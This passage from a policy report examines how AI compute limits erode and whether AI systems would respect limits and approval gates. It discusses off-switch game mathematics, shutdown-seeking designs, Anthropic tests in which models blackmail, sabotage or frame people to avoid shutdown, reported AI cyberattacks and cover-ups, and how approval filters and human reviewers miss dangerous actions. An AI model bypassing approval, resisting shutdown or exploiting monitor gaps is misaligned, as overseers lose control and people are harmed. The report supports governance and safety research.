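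## Whether developers can get around a limit

Even if every developer accepts a limit, some may obey its wording and still build the system it was meant to prevent. This is possible because most limits apply to a proxy for the real concern. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a regulator counts training computation instead. Similarly, a finance director worried about fraud sets a $10,000 limit because software can check the amount of a payment but not the reason for it.

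A computation threshold becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve, because the same computation produces a stronger model. Developers can also stay under a threshold deliberately. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies its rules to models above 10^26 FLOP and its strictest ones to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry companies will stop just short of the computation threshold or arrange their business to stay under the revenue line. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the rules despite being about as capable as one just over the threshold.

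### Routes around a ceiling on training

The most important way around a limit is to use better methods, which a developer can do without intending to evade anything. Better methods include better training data as well as new algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that most of the gains may come from better data.

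Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save even more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% of the computation to train. If a rule counts only the small model's own training, a developer with a large model can use it to produce strong small models that stay under the ceiling. Aguirre's ceiling would in principle prevent this, because it covers all the computation behind an output, including the larger model's. But a developer can also distil a competitor's model by buying access and collecting its answers, and may not know how much computation went into that model.

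A developer can also train a model less and let it think for longer, because a ceiling on training runs doesn't cover computation used after training. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem take 2 × 10^17 FLOP. If training took 10^24 FLOP, the model could reason at this length five million times before it had used as much computation as its training. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference as well if longer thinking made permitted models dangerous. He adds that if the danger required a very large amount of thinking, it could arise only in big data centres that inspectors would already be watching.

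The last way around a limit is to split the work among small clusters. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Seven such clusters, linked over the internet and running at full speed, could reach the agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half months. They would take longer in practice because they would spend time exchanging data, but methods for training across distant machines are improving. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them, though a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. Governments could also lower the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored, but then inspectors would have to visit many more owners.

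### How fast a ceiling erodes

Suppose methods become r times as efficient each year. After t years, a developer under a ceiling of L can do what once took L × r^t. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling to L ÷ r^t.

Aguirre's ceiling is 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that methods become about three times as efficient each year, which would make them about 27 times as efficient after three years. Developers could then do within the ceiling what once took 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. To offset this gain, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

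An estimate of threefold a year now looks too low. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year for all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^27 ceiling allows after three years, in today's terms | Ceiling that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
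| 2-fold | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^30 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 1.3 × 10^32 FLOP | 8 × 10^21 FLOP |

At the rate of tenfold a year, three years of progress would cancel out the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's ceiling and Scher and colleagues'. To stay as strict over that time, Scher and colleagues' ceiling would also have to fall, from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 17 hours to reach 10^21, so without restrictions on research, inspectors would soon have to worry about single chips.

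None of these rates deserves much weight on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the required computation halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The published estimates that Epoch AI reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Data points are scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon score too highly on any one test for it to show a long trend. With so few data points, a method can produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one of its own methods, used carelessly, could report an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a year.

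MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the serious estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls once some model has reached it. It finds that the minimum halves every two months, though the result depends on subjective weights for the different levels of capability. This estimate is also the most relevant to a ceiling, because a regulator who has set one just below a known danger needs to know how quickly that danger will take less computation to reach. But the fall might be slower under a ceiling that everyone obeyed, because developers who catch up can learn from the outputs of larger models, and the ceiling would stop those models from getting any larger.

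A ceiling on training computation might also slow the efficiency gains that help developers get around it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more computation in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If training runs stopped growing, the savings from these changes would stop growing too.

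Counting on this would be risky, because the paper extrapolates from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to models trained with 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is consistent with better data being the explanation. Its tenfold estimate predates the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to advance drastically faster.

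### Why the price of AI falls at a different rate

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. This is close to the tenfold figure, but the two measure different things. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

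That is the price of running a finished model, but a ceiling applies to the computation used to train one. The price also falls when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a smaller profit, and neither lets a developer train a stronger model under the same ceiling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold a year after it looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware.

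Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A regulator who lowered a training ceiling to match these prices would partly be tracking profit margins. Prices are a better guide to limits on thinking, because an accounts agent allowed to spend a dollar on each decision could think far more each year as prices fell.

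### The gaps in SB 27

Developers could use most of these routes to get around California's SB 27, which includes a research compute cap and a waiting period. Its sponsors still have time to change it, since the legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

The biggest gap is the exemption for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A developer could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research the day training ends. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already outperform the older, larger models that developers could still use under a wait of several months. They also worry that companies might avoid the research compute cap by using only small models, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

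How much the exemption matters depends on the length of the wait, which the bill leaves blank. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 a year earlier. At MIRI's figure of 60-fold a year, it matches one from about seven months earlier. So if the wait were 90 days, a developer whose large models took 10^26 FLOP or more would usually do better to keep using its latest large model than to switch to a new small one, unless progress is now even faster or the small model learned from a large one. If the wait were nine months, the exemption could undo much of the delay.

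An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with erosion differently. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the bill also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer expected it to match what models above that line could do in 2024. This threshold doesn't erode as methods improve, but it relies on the developer to predict how capable the model will be, and the developer has an incentive to predict too low.

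Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that under SB 27, the state's emergency services office would revise the caps every quarter. That could keep the permitted research share from becoming too high as companies buy more chips, but it wouldn't help with models that fall outside the cap.

The bill also leaves a gap by measuring computing power in operations and letting each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones. Each new chip performs four times as many operations as an old one but is only twice as useful for research, because its memory limits its performance. If the company does all its research on the old chips, it can report that research takes 20% of its operations, although it takes a third of the company's useful capacity. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wider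 mix of chips have more room to do this, which is also unfair to the others. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish the rates they used to convert their chips into a common unit.

The definition of a covered developer has a similar weakness. Its $1 billion test counts only spending on research into models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might avoid being covered by moving enough of that spending to smaller models.

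Research can also move to other firms. A developer may sell a new model to customers during the waiting period, and a start-up may use that model to look for better training methods. The start-up has no waiting period, and its work doesn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the developer will then obtain the results, perhaps by buying the start-up or hiring its staff. The bill forbids a developer from using the output of a model still in its waiting period to substantially improve its own training, but it would be hard to prove where an idea came from. elifland and romeo distinguish waiting periods that apply only inside the company from ones that also apply to customers. The second kind would stop start-ups from using a model this way, but it would also keep every new model off the market until its waiting period ends.

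Enforcement would also be weak. The regulator could not audit developers' reports before independent verification starts in October 2028, and the bill has no criminal penalties. The alternative to the revenue-based fine is $1 million a day. If the legislature set the revenue-based fine very low, a developer could break one rule all year for $365 million, about a third of the smallest research budget the bill covers. A developer that expected to win the race might well pay it. Larsen and Dean want companies to start reporting their use of computing as soon as possible, in a form that carries real liability, such as their financial disclosures.

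### What chips and inspectors could reveal

Supporters of limits reply that a developer can't easily hide a large project, because it needs thousands of chips and very few companies make them. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold. He doesn't expect a simpler way of making chips soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

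Smugglers already get around controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion in chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy about 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Running together at full speed, they could reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in four months. Smuggled chips probably cost more and end up with many different buyers, but the amount is large enough to matter.

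Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A meter would count the operations each chip performs. With attestation, the chip would also sign a record of the program and data it used, and an auditor could rerun part of the job to check the record. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training new models from running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms for this don't exist yet, so the agreement they propose would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Barnett says that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off as a last resort and let rivals confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing AI too.

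A research compute cap needs more detailed records, because permitted and forbidden work can look the same in measurements of a chip's activity. Larsen and Dean propose that a company's logs record which AI agent started each research job and which other jobs it launched. The logs would also mark any computing done for customers whose output the company later used for training, since that computing both serves customers and supplies training data. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their text, so the logs would contain no transcript of their work, and the company might be able to hide research there.

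Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must establish that the computing they can see is used as the company claims, and that there is none they can't see. He argues that almost every limit on development depends on this, even a waiting period, which doesn't itself restrict computing. A company with a hidden data centre could run the forbidden model there. Larsen and Dean worry most about computing outside the company's own records and about research that it puts in the wrong category. They add that neither requires an outright lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target may interpret every doubtful case in the company's favour.

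Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, are better placed than a meter to catch this because they can ask a researcher what a "safety" project is for. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations the following month. These arrangements are voluntary, but AB 1, which California legislators introduced on the same day as SB 27, would make embedded evaluators compulsory, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with actual enforcement and a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

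| Check | What exists now | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | A concentrated supply chain and export controls | International tracking of all AI chips, with inspections |
| Metering and attestation | Chips that can sign messages with a secret key | Tamper-resistant proof of what a chip has been doing |
| Logs of computing use | Companies' own records | Regular public totals that auditors have checked |
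| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary access at Anthropic and OpenAI | A legal requirement in California |

If governments built all of this, they could probably detect a secret training run on the scale of today's largest models. They would be much less likely to notice a training method that a researcher took to a new employer, or a stolen model running on a few chips.

### Limits that fail slowly and limits that fail at once

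A compute ceiling normally fails slowly. If the effective computation of the models it permits grows tenfold a year, it grows about 21% a month, so a regulator who keeps testing those models has time to lower the ceiling. The ceiling could also fail suddenly if researchers discovered a far more efficient way to train models, or if someone secretly trained a dangerous model, which would then need only a few chips to run.

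Caps on research compute weaken gradually as companies buy more chips and stretch the definition of what counts as research. Token limits also loosen as models learn to do more with each token. The harm from breaking a waiting period depends on how much computing the developer uses. A researcher who secretly runs the newest model on a few chips gains little, but a developer that runs it in a hidden data centre could cancel the effect of the wait entirely.

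A rule that only delays training runs can seem to work for months and then fail suddenly, when the next run uses all the better methods developed during the delay. Lifland points out that rivals could also steal those methods in the meantime. He would therefore slow the research as well as the runs.

Removing an ability stops working as soon as someone gives the model the missing documents or retrains it, and a developer that has published the weights can't take them back. An approval gate can also fail immediately if a company lets a single irreversible payment bypass it, even if people properly checked the previous thousand payments.

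A cap that fails slowly can be repaired in time only if someone is measuring the failure. SB 27 would not require an independent check of a developer's figures until its cap had been in force for 18 months. By then, if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model trained with just under the exemption's compute threshold could do what had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap began.

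## Whether a capable system would keep to its limits

An AI system may have reason to get around a limit even if everyone responsible for the system wants the limit to hold. This matters little for a ceiling on training compute, but much more for approval gates and thinking limits, which have to restrain a system that is already running.

### Why most goals favour removing a limit

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to take over other machines. It would have these reasons even if nobody gave it a fear of death or a dislike of people.

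Omohundro, an AI researcher, expects a capable system to treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers blocked access to its own code, it would look for a way past the block whenever changing the code would help it achieve its goals. He argues that giving the system an aversion to changing its code would fail too, because it could build a second program to do the work.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a few intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Limits on AI interfere with several of these aims. For example, limiting a system's thinking holds back its intelligence, and capping its computing power restricts its resources.

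Suppose the accounts agent cares only about saving money and has a plan that would save $100,000. It thinks the finance director is 60% likely to approve the plan, so asking her is worth $60,000 on average. If the agent had a 5% chance of being stopped when it bypassed her, bypassing her would be worth $95,000, and it would do so. If that chance were 50%, bypassing her would be worth $50,000, and the agent would ask. Good security can therefore make an agent with bad aims respect a limit, but only while the security keeps up with the agent's abilities.

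These arguments rest on assumptions about the system. Omohundro assumes that it chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He thinks powerful systems will become like this even if they don't start that way, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever.

Bostrom assumes an agent that has a goal extending into the future and is intelligent enough to see what would help achieve it. He allows that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one that would have to give up a lot to get more resources may not seek them. But a modest goal doesn't always stop an agent from seeking resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring them to check that it had made 32, if it lost nothing by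 doing so.

The arguments show that a system with these properties would have a reason to remove a limit, but not that it will. Omohundro himself defined these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", in a passage that Bostrom quotes.

### The nearest permitted alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects that if designers forbid whatever a system does wrong, it will switch to the most similar plan the rule allows. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI told to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on their list, then paying people to give others heroin. After each correction, the AI goes back to telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, so the programmers think they have solved the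 problem, but the problem returns when the AI becomes able to think of more options.

The same could happen in the accounts office. Suppose paying suppliers late would save $50,000 a year, disputing trivial errors in their invoices would save $48,000, and negotiating honest discounts would save $20,000. If the company forbids late payment, the agent switches to disputing invoices, which delays payment just as effectively. The rule reduces the savings by $2,000 and does almost nothing for the suppliers.

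Arbital gives three conditions for this problem. The system must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the setting must be too complicated for people to list all the alternatives, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. A rule against taking the centre square works there because people can check all nine squares. Chess is far more complicated, but it fails the third condition because programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need an endless series of corrections.

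As a remedy, Arbital suggests listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. The company could let its agent pay approved suppliers the invoiced amount on the due date and require approval for everything else. The agent's honest new ideas would then have to wait for approval too.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would choose to let a person stop it. In the model, an agent with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

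The plan is worth u to the human, and switching off is worth 0. She knows u, but the agent has only a rough idea of it. The agent's aim is to do what is best for her, so it compares the average value to her of each choice:

acting = E[u]

switching off = 0

deferring to a faultless human = E[max(u, 0)]

E means the average over the values the agent thinks possible, weighted by probability. A faultless human allows the plan when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so she receives the larger of u and 0. So deferring is never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

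Suppose the accounts agent thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the finance director and a 10% chance of being worth −20. The choices are then worth:

acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The agent should ask, even though it is 90% sure the plan is good. Asking is worth 2 more because it avoids a 10% chance of losing 20.

But the director may make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth:

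0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This falls to 7, the value of acting, when e is 2/11, or about 18%. Above that error rate, an agent that wants only what is best for the director will stop asking her. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
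|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

If an agent is certain what it should do, a single possible mistake by the human is enough to remove its incentive to let the human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

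Their own model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so errors do less harm than they would at a fixed rate. At one setting of their formula, the director would refuse 12% of plans worth +10 but allow only 2% of plans worth −20. Deferring to her would be worth about 7.9 in the example above, so the agent would still ask.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends the agent information about her preferences. When she is not fully rational, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

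### What the game means for approval gates

Schulman's leash, which the model enforces, depends on the model choosing to ask a human. In the off-switch game, an agent becomes less willing to ask as it becomes more confident, and a more capable agent will often have good reason to be confident. An overconfident agent is just as unwilling, because its choice depends on what it believes. A reviewer accurate enough for last year's agent to consult might therefore be too unreliable for this year's.

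The kind of mistake matters too. In the example, the director's mistakes reduce the value of asking her by 11e, with 9e coming from refusing good plans and only 2e from allowing bad ones. If she refused everything, asking her would be worth nothing. If she approved everything, asking would be worth 7, the same as acting without her. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the gate, but the gate wouldn't stop any bad plans.

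Delay also gives an agent less reason to ask for approval. In the same example, an agent would bypass even a director who never made mistakes if waiting for her reduced the payoff by more than 2. Outside enforcement gives the agent more reason to ask. If bypassing her carried an expected penalty of 5, acting alone would be worth only 2, and the agent would keep asking until her error rate reached about 64%. A company that wants its agent to follow an approval requirement therefore has a reason to make approval quick and bypassing difficult.

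Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what the human wants makes an agent less useful, and that this loss grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't just make an agent as uncertain as possible. The paper also assumed that the agent can learn what the human wants only from her decision. An agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

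The most important assumption is that the agent wants what is best for the human. If an agent cares only about cutting costs, the director's refusal of a plan shows it only that she dislikes the plan, which is irrelevant to its goal. The game explains how an aligned agent's aims could lead it to respect an approval gate, but gives no reason to expect the same of a misaligned agent. The gate would therefore still need outside enforcement.

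### Making shutdown the goal

If a system resists limits that conflict with its goal, its designers could try making those limits part of the goal. Bostrom's convergence thesis gives some support to this approach, because a system that really wanted to stay within its limits would have a reason to preserve that aim.

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't achieve that. A weak system would get on with its work because it couldn't switch itself off, while a dangerously strong one would shut itself down.

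The setup has two sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner sandbox, which its designers make weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. A simple, reliable off switch sits between the two. For example, designers worried about the AI gaining unrestricted internet access might create a public web page that switches it off as soon as it visits. If they worried about manipulation, they could set puzzles about what people are thinking that are easier than manipulating someone.

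This resembles one of Bostrom's tripwires, except that the AI's goal is to set it off. An AI that would hide its abilities from an ordinary tripwire would have no reason to hide them from this one. If the accounts agent learned how to break into the bank's systems, it would use that skill to reach its off switch instead.

Conitzer warns that the idea is far from foolproof. The AI might choose a destructive way to switch itself off, such as blowing up the world, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might also change a great deal during a long period of preparation. People could come to depend on a system that worked well for years and then suddenly found a way to switch itself off.

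His informal proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI depends on four assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must have a weaker version that is still enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system at that intermediate level before they build a dangerous one. That system must immediately use the switch, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems.

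The second assumption is more plausible if capability grows slowly, so a pacing rule would help. The fourth conflicts with competition between developers, because a company whose valuable new system keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer says that doing so without first understanding what had happened would make the safeguard pointless.

The third assumption is that developers can give an AI a goal and know that the AI will pursue it. Conitzer notes that today's language models don't simply follow the goal in their instructions, because their training also shapes what they do. A model trained to complete every task might delay switching itself off until it had finished its other work. He presents the idea as a possible addition to other safety methods, and warns against letting it create false confidence.

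### How far trained restraint carries over

Developers more often try to build restraint into a model's character through training. Training can't cover every opportunity a model might have to break a limit, so the restraint has to carry over to new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by putting models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would help them reach a goal or avoid shutdown. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

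| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much text | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most encouraging result. They were quite unlike the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the tests. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

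In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Good results on a test can be misleading when a developer has trained the model for that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the ones in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training.

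What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour after each had read different documents about the values it should have. The models adopted different values. An accounts agent that always asks before large payments might therefore have learned to respect the director's authority, or only to ask when an amount is above $10,000. Its behaviour would look the same either way until it met a case where the two lessons led to different actions.

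By December, Anthropic's view of its own training had become less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

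The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over and didn't claim that all of it does. They acknowledged that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and their scenarios didn't include instructions to obey a spending limit or a waiting period. The results support using trained restraint as an extra safeguard, but they don't justify relying on it alone to hold a more capable system to a limit.

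### Models that don't maximise anything

One reply to Omohundro and Yudkowsky is that they describe a kind of system nobody is building. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano agreed that an AI told to maximise something, with exceptions for a few bad methods, looked doomed. He therefore expected sensible developers to build something else, such as his approval-directed agents. Yudkowsky answered that those agents would probably turn out to maximise something too, once somebody worked out the details.

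Current language models are some evidence for Christiano's view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most of them pretty well aligned. Even the blackmail may not have come from a fixed goal. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

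This is less reassuring than it sounds. In one blackmail test, the model reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from serving its goal, so it had to act. That is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Knowing that the model had picked up this reasoning from fiction wouldn't help the engineer being blackmailed. As far as anyone knows, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't pure maximisers either.

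Future systems may also come closer to the theory. Conitzer expects AI companies to make their agents' decisions as close to optimal as they can, especially when handling customers' purchases. A customer would rather have an agent that finds the cheapest flight than one that gives up early. evhub has a good opinion of current models but remains very worried about future ones.

### A limit that only has to last for a while

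Another reply builds on Carlsmith's point that even a temporary limit can give people more time to work on alignment. A limit that a superintelligence could break may still hold weaker systems long enough for that work. Omohundro's argument concerns sufficiently powerful systems, and Bostrom says that an agent becomes more likely to recognise what would help it as its intelligence increases. A weaker system may not recognise that a limit is in its way, or may be unable to do anything about it.

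How long a limit lasts depends on how quickly the system it restrains improves. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of breaking its limit in the first month, and that this chance doubles every six months as new versions replace old ones. The chance that it breaks the limit at least once is about 9% over two years and about 80% over four. If a capability cap kept the system at its original level, the four-year chance would be only about 5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an approval gate or a thinking limit is much more likely to last if a capability cap or pacing rule also restrains how fast the system improves.

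## Whether human reviewers can judge what they approve

Even if an agent stops at every approval gate, how well the gate protects people depends on the reviewer. She needs enough time to check each action, and she has to pay attention and understand the action well enough to recognise a bad one. A finance director with a free afternoon may still approve a request without reading it, or may read every word but not know enough tax law to see what is wrong.

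### Time

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. Checking them all takes 83 hours, so the company needs eleven people who do nothing else. If 10 of the actions are harmful and the reviewers catch 80% of those, two still go ahead every day.

Few reviewers have that much time. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says that overseers have many cases and "a tight schedule".

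Software can save reviewers most of the work by flagging suspicious actions. Checking a flagged 1% takes only 50 minutes. But reviewers then see only the actions the software flags, so much of the risk now lies in the software missing a dangerous one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter of this kind. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks whether each command is safe, replacing the programmer's approval. Its quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous cases.

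The table applies those rates to the 10,000 actions, assuming that people review everything the filter flags and catch 80% of the harmful actions they see.

| What people review | Number of actions | Time per day | Harmful actions that go ahead, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 83 hours | 2 |
| What the first stage flags | About 860 | 7 hours | 2.5 |
| What both stages flag | About 48 | 24 minutes | 3.4 |

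Using both stages saves more than 82 hours and lets through 1.4 more harmful actions each day. That trade may be worthwhile if the actions are edits to a draft, and terrible if they are transfers from the company's bank account. The reviewers could spend some of the saved time on the flagged actions. At ten minutes each, the 48 would take one person a working day. But even if she caught every harmful action among them, 1.7 a day would still go ahead because the filter had not flagged them.

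Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

### Attention

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People follow a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, even if they have evidence against it, and they overlook problems the machine didn't flag. Approval requests encourage the first kind, since the agent has already chosen the action. Filters encourage the second, because people come to assume that anything unflagged is safe. Repetition makes both mistakes more likely. For example, a director who has approved 200 sound payments in a row has learned that approval is nearly always the right answer.

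Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they read some requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect design preferences rather than safety concerns.

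Anthropic also tested how often people catch dangerous commands. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

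If the eleven reviewers in the earlier example caught 13.6% of harmful actions, they would let through between eight and nine of the ten each day. A well-meaning agent would also have less reason to ask reviewers that unreliable.

Real users may do better than these testers, who had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better in the trial. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The trial also didn't include anyone reviewing commands from a human colleague, so it can't separate deference to a machine from ordinary boredom.

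Many users turn off approval for some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival coding tool Cursor, say that people stop reading carefully after enough approval prompts.

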